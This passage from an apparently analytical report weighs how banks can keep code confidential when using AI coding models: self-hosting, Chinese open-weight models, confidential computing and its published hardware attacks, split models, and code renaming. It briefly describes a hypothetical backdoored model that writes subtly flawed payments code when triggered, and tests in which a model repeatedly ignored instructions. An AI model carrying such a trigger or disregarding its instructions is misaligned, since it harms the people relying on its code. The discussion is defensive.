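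CAISI adds that anyone who hosts an open model can remove all its safeguards. An intruder who reached the bank's model server could therefore use a capable model to find flaws, on the same network as the code. The bank's security team should watch for unusual volumes of requests, accounts active at odd hours and prompts that ask for exploits. Security staff will trigger some of these alarms during ordinary work.

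### The debate over Chinese open-weight models

Every open model in the table of test scores comes from a Chinese company. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published a report on American companies' use of such models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the inquiry began in April with a focus on where the models come from, how their developers trained them and how companies acquire them. Its examples were Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes Cursor.

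The chairmen compare the models with network equipment from Huawei, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that models could be harder to remove, because developers can adapt and rename them until nobody knows their origin. This argument has some support. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A bank that buys a "private" coding model from a small vendor may be running one of them, so it should ask the vendor to name the original model in writing.

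According to the report, companies use these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and perform almost as well as the best American systems. It concedes that no US open-weight model competes with them on price and performance. Mark Montgomery, a security expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies focused on costs will ignore security. This seems too harsh on a bank that adopts a Chinese model to keep its code in-house.

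Public tests give some support to the report's technical concern that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. That would be a serious fault in an agent with access to payments code. The weak safeguards that CAISI and Anthropic measured mainly make the models more useful to criminals, and a bank faces that risk whichever model it runs itself.

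The same is true of the report's most alarming example. Between late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The banks were the targets, so the example is not evidence about whether running DeepSeek's weights is safe. A ban on Chinese models inside those banks would not have stopped the attacker from downloading one.

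A hidden trigger is a more relevant danger for a self-hosting bank. A developer could in theory train a model to write subtly flawed code when it recognises, say, a Western payments system. None of these tests was designed to find such a trigger, and testing would be very unlikely to reveal one because the model would otherwise behave normally. Any developer's model carries this risk. Human review and security scanning of every change would catch some flawed code, and an agent without write access to the main repository could do less harm.

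### Chinese weights and Chinese services

Where a Chinese model runs matters more for confidentiality than who trained it. A weights file contains only numbers and cannot send data anywhere. Moonshot receives every prompt that an engineer sends to Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service, but it receives nothing if a bank runs the model on its own machines with an agent and gateway that the bank has tested for outgoing traffic.

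Airbnb chose an arrangement between these two. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on service providers' infrastructure in the US, and that an assistant there handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. The providers could technically read the conversations, but Alibaba does not receive them.

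Other software from a model's developer needs separate scrutiny. Z.ai's coding agent, ZCode, uploaded users' projects to the company. A bank that ran Z.ai's model with a different agent would have avoided those uploads, but one that used ZCode with another company's model might not have.

Even with self-hosting, the bank depends on developers to keep releasing new models. The House report says that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro under its own licence. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, the bank's downloaded copy would keep working but would fall further behind newer models each month.

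American rules could tighten as well. The report's 12 recommendations, which are not law, include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, which in the US includes banks and hospitals. In September Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A bank can prepare cheaply by keeping a second open model, such as one of Mistral's, tested and ready behind the same gateway. If it had to switch, it would need to repeat its validation and accept any loss of quality, but not rebuild the system around the model.

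## Can a hosted model process code that its host cannot read?

Self-hosting keeps a bank's code away from vendors, but the bank usually gets a weaker model and often pays more for it. Some newer techniques would let the bank rent a model without showing the host its code. The host can process the code in hardware designed to keep the host from reading it, or the bank can run part of the model itself or disguise the code before sending it.

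Customer-managed keys protect only stored copies of the code, so they do not stop the host from reading it while the model processes it as readable text. During processing, the server's operating system and its hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on the server, can both read the prompt in memory (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*).

Homomorphic encryption could in principle let a host compute on code that stays encrypted throughout, but it is far too slow for coding. *OpenPcc* (2026) cites a system that generates about 0.2 tokens per second. At that speed, the 70,000 tokens assumed for one agent session in the earlier cost estimate would take about four days.

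### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's software never has. Intel's version for processors is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's recent graphics processors extend the protection to the chips that run the model. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the combination protects prompts, answers, the key-value cache and the model's weights, including while they travel between chips.

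The bank also needs proof that the host is really running such a machine. The hardware provides it through attestation, a signed record of the software that the machine loaded. The Canadian AI company Cohere sells a service of this kind, Model Vault Encrypted. Based on Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, a request from the payments engineer would go through these steps:

1. The protected machine starts, and its chips record a fingerprint of the firmware, the operating system and the software that runs the model.
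2. The machine creates a pair of encryption keys. The private key stays in protected memory, and the signed evidence includes the public key.
3. A proxy program on the bank's own network checks the evidence. On AMD machines it sends a fresh random number, so the host cannot replay an old reply, and then checks the processor's answer itself. On Intel machines it checks a token from Intel's attestation service.
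4. The proxy compares the fingerprints with an approved list. If they differ, it refuses to connect, and no code leaves the bank.
5. The proxy encrypts the prompt with the public key, so the machines that pass it along cannot read it.
6. The protected machine decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer. Each response carries a certificate, which the bank could keep for its auditors.

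Attestation shows which software is running, but that software can read the code and could log it. Cohere's documentation describes the software as open source and built so that outsiders can reproduce its fingerprints. In September 2026, however, Kerner described the release of the full stack as planned, so a bank should confirm that the source is available. Some firmware from chip makers and cloud platforms remains closed source. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the host can still see the timing and size of requests and which model receives them.

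The protection slows the model only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown below 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. A larger model does more computing for each token that crosses the encrypted links, so encryption takes up a smaller share of the time. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) likewise found the delay negligible for models as large as Qwen-32B.

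### What a bank could buy in 2026

Cohere launched the encrypted service on 16 September 2026 at the same price as its standard one. Cohere's *Supported Models* lists several models for code, including its own North Mini Code, Mistral's Devstral, and models from the Qwen and GPT-OSS families. Each runs on one H100 graphics processor, whose 80 gigabytes of memory hold at most 80 billion parameters at eight bits each. Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters, would not fit. The service currently runs only in the United States, but Cohere plans to add larger models and regions in the EU and Canada.

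Smaller companies sell similar services. Phala's *Confidential AI Models* offers models through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, and Tinfoil hosts customers' own software on several protected graphics processors at once. Google Cloud rents protected machines called Confidential G4. A bank could run an open model on one, which would make its private cloud deployment harder for Google to read.

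The strongest closed models are not available in a form that prevents the host from reading the code. Anthropic has published a research design in which the customer's request arrives encrypted and only protected hardware decrypts it. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy infrastructure, calls the field "an open area of exploration" in *Improving Safety with Privacy* and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

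Hardware is one obstacle. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Google, Amazon and NVIDIA, and Google's chips did not yet support confidential computing when elsiejang1 examined them in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Abuse monitoring is another obstacle. If the host cannot read prompts, software inside the protected machine has to check them for misuse. Anthropic suggests that the hardware could require a safety classifier's approval before it runs a request. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and Private Safety Processing limit what the vendor stores and what its staff can see, but the vendor's servers still process readable text.

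A hospital that buys a confidential service would still need a business associate agreement (BAA) with the vendor, because HHS treats providers that hold encrypted patient data as business associates even if they don't have the key. An EU bank would still have to treat the vendor as an ICT supplier under DORA.

### Published attacks on the hardware

Researchers have broken these protections repeatedly, usually from the position of the party they are supposed to keep out, the host.

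| Attack | Made public | Hardware | Access needed | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel, AMD, NVIDIA | A device fitted to the server's memory, and control of the operating system's kernel | Encrypted data and, on Intel, the keys that sign attestations |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | AMD | Privileged control of the host server | Can run code inside the protected machine |
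| Fabricked | April 2026 | AMD | Control of the host's software | Reads and changes memory; forges attestations |
| TDXRay | Undated | Intel | Control of the host's software | Sees which memory addresses the machine uses |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel, AMD | Brief physical access, and control of the server's software | Makes the machine use old data; forges attestations on Intel |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | AMD | Control of the hypervisor | Reads data from inside the processor |
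| Mior | November 2026 | AMD | Control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (start-up firmware) | Reads and changes memory; forges attestations |

A forged attestation is worse than a leak of one prompt, because the bank's proxy would approve an unprotected machine. In TEE.fail, researchers used stolen keys to pass NVIDIA's check while running work outside the protected hardware. The attack takes about three minutes, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). The DDRop device costs less than $200 to build, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*. It silently discards writes to memory, so the processor keeps using the old contents. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares the memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates, in which an old line still looks valid.

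Intel and AMD do not promise to stop attackers with physical access to the server. Intel (2025) kept such attacks out of scope after the TEE.fail attack, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix.

Software attacks are more worrying for a bank because the attacker doesn't have to visit the data centre. Tom's Hardware reports that one of them, Fabricked, worked every time. *Mior* (2026) describes how, while the server starts, a host can redirect the security processor's reads and writes to a device the host controls. The start-up checks pass, but critical memory protections never take effect. AMD dated its first fixes for Mior and Skyfall 12 August and planned to give server makers further firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. A bank can require a minimum patch level in its attestation policy, but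 a host already using Mior could also forge the patch level in the attestation report.

TDXRay can follow which parts of memory a protected machine reads, without decrypting anything. This could expose AI prompts, because splitting text into tokens involves looking up fragments in a table, and the pattern of lookups might reveal the text. *OTRO* (2026) proposes a way to hide those lookups. AMD's *TDXRay* treats such side channels as known and out of scope, and leaves developers to write software that does not leak through them.

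Even with these flaws, confidential computing is an improvement on ordinary hosting, where an administrator can read memory without attacking anything. It would probably stop a curious employee or an intruder with a stolen support password. But a host might well succeed if it set out to read a customer's code, or if a government compelled it to. SecurityWeek considered StackWarp unlikely to be used in the real world, and the researchers demonstrated Mior and Skyfall only in a laboratory.

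### Splitting the model between the bank and the host

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and a customer can run some of them itself. NOIR, which Nguyen and colleagues published in January 2026, splits open-weight models this way. CodeLlama-7B has 32 layers, and a bank would run the first layer and the last four. The bank's first layer turns the prompt into embeddings, the host's 27 layers process them, and the bank's last four layers turn the result into code.

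Sending embeddings instead of text hides much less than one might expect. The first layer, which produces the embeddings, comes from a public model, so the host can run it on public code and train another model to reconstruct text from the embeddings. Against a split model with no further protection, Nguyen and colleagues recovered the gist of 96% of prompts without test cases, judged by text-similarity scores. With test cases included, the figure fell to about half because the attack handled long prompts badly.

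The code that the model wrote was easier to recover. The host could pass the embeddings through its own layers and then the public version of the last four layers, and read the answer. This recovered the gist of at least 97% of the answers. In about 46% of cases, the recovered code also passed at least one of the tests that the original passed. Keeping the client's retrained layers secret made little difference. A repository index that stores embeddings instead of code may have a similar weakness.

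NOIR therefore gives the client a private vocabulary. It replaces some of the numbers that represent each token with the matching numbers from other tokens, preferring similar values, and gives each token a secret random position in the vocabulary. The client then retrains its layers to cope with the changes. The strength of the protection depends on ε, the same kind of limit that Liu and colleagues applied to training data in PrivCode. For a vocabulary of *V* tokens, the host's chance of identifying a token from its altered numbers is at most

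*e*^ε ÷ (*e*^ε + *V* − 1).

The table applies this formula to settings that Nguyen and colleagues tested on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems.

| Model and setting | Host's highest possible chance per token | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, ε = 1 | about 1 in 12,000 | 32.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B, ε = 13 | 93% | 41.7% |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B, ε = 27 | over 99.99% | 65.2% |

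The settings with good coding scores therefore have almost no mathematical guarantee. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that at ε = 13, the host's chance of recovering the gist of a 200-token prompt is below 5.5 × 10⁻¹¹, but their proof contains an error. They assume that the chance of getting at least a certain share of the tokens right is no higher than the chance of getting exactly that share right, when it is always equal or higher.

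The experiments are better evidence. At ε = 1, attacks recovered the gist of about 7% of MBPP prompts. At ε = 27, with CodeQwen and far more training data, they recovered none, and the model solved 65.2% of problems, compared with 67.9% without the protection. This shows that the known attacks fail, but a better attack might succeed.

NOIR's threat model is also narrow, since it assumes an honest-but-curious host and excludes employees who leak the private vocabulary. Nguyen and colleagues concede that a host could retrain its own layers to cancel some of the noise.

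Speed depends on the distance between the bank and the host, because they exchange data for every token the model writes. With both in the same cloud region, NOIR produced 21.5 tokens per second, compared with 23 for the unsplit model. An extra 30 milliseconds of network delay per token would cut NOIR's speed to about 13 tokens per second. At 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, the 61,400 tokens of the payments session would generate about 500 megabytes of traffic.

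The method needs a host that will provide a model's first and last layers, which in practice limits it to open models. In a pilot that treated the host's layers as a closed model, the system solved 12.4% of MBPP problems, which Nguyen and colleagues call far from usable. Their best public version, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved 83.6% of MBPP and 47.2% of the harder BigCodeBench. Both benchmarks consist of short, self-contained tasks, so the scores don't show whether a split model could trace a payments bug through a repository.

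### Disguising the code before sending it

A company can also change the code itself, which can be done with any vendor's model, including closed ones, but random changes ruin the answers. Nguyen and colleagues tested one method that swaps tokens for others and one that adds fresh noise to each token's embedding. The swapping method changed nearly every token in a prompt. Neither method produced a correct solution to any problem at any setting.

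Consistent renaming should do much less damage, because the program still runs. It also hides less. Suppose the bank's fraud-scoring code contains this invented rule:

```
def score_transfer(amount, country, hour):
    if amount > 9400 and hour < 5:
        return 30
```

After renaming, the host would receive this:

```
def f1(a, b, c):
    if a > 9400 and c < 5:
        return 30
```

Renaming the identifiers in a bank's transfer code removes the references to transfers but leaves the thresholds and logic, which are the valuable part, unchanged. It also removes clues that help the model work out what the code is for. Coding agents make renaming harder because the same names appear in stack traces, logs and database queries. The bank would need software that renames all of them consistently and reverses the changes in the model's answer, and one missed log line could reveal the original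 names.

Masking secrets reduces output quality much less, because a model rarely needs the actual password to fix the code that uses it. An exception would be a password containing a character that breaks the connection string, because the placeholder would hide the cause of the fault. Masking secrets does not hide the rest of the code from the host.

Sending only fragments reduces exposure most when the engineer already knows where the fault is. Based on the earlier *ContextBench* figures, sending only the relevant code would cut the amount sent by between a third and two thirds. But an agent opens irrelevant files mostly because it is still looking for the fault, and it cannot find a cause that lies outside the few files it is given.

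A bank considering renaming could run 50 past repairs to its own code through the agent twice, once with the original code and once with the renamed version, and count how many fixes pass the tests each time. To judge the privacy gained, it could ask an engineer from another team to work out what the renamed code does.
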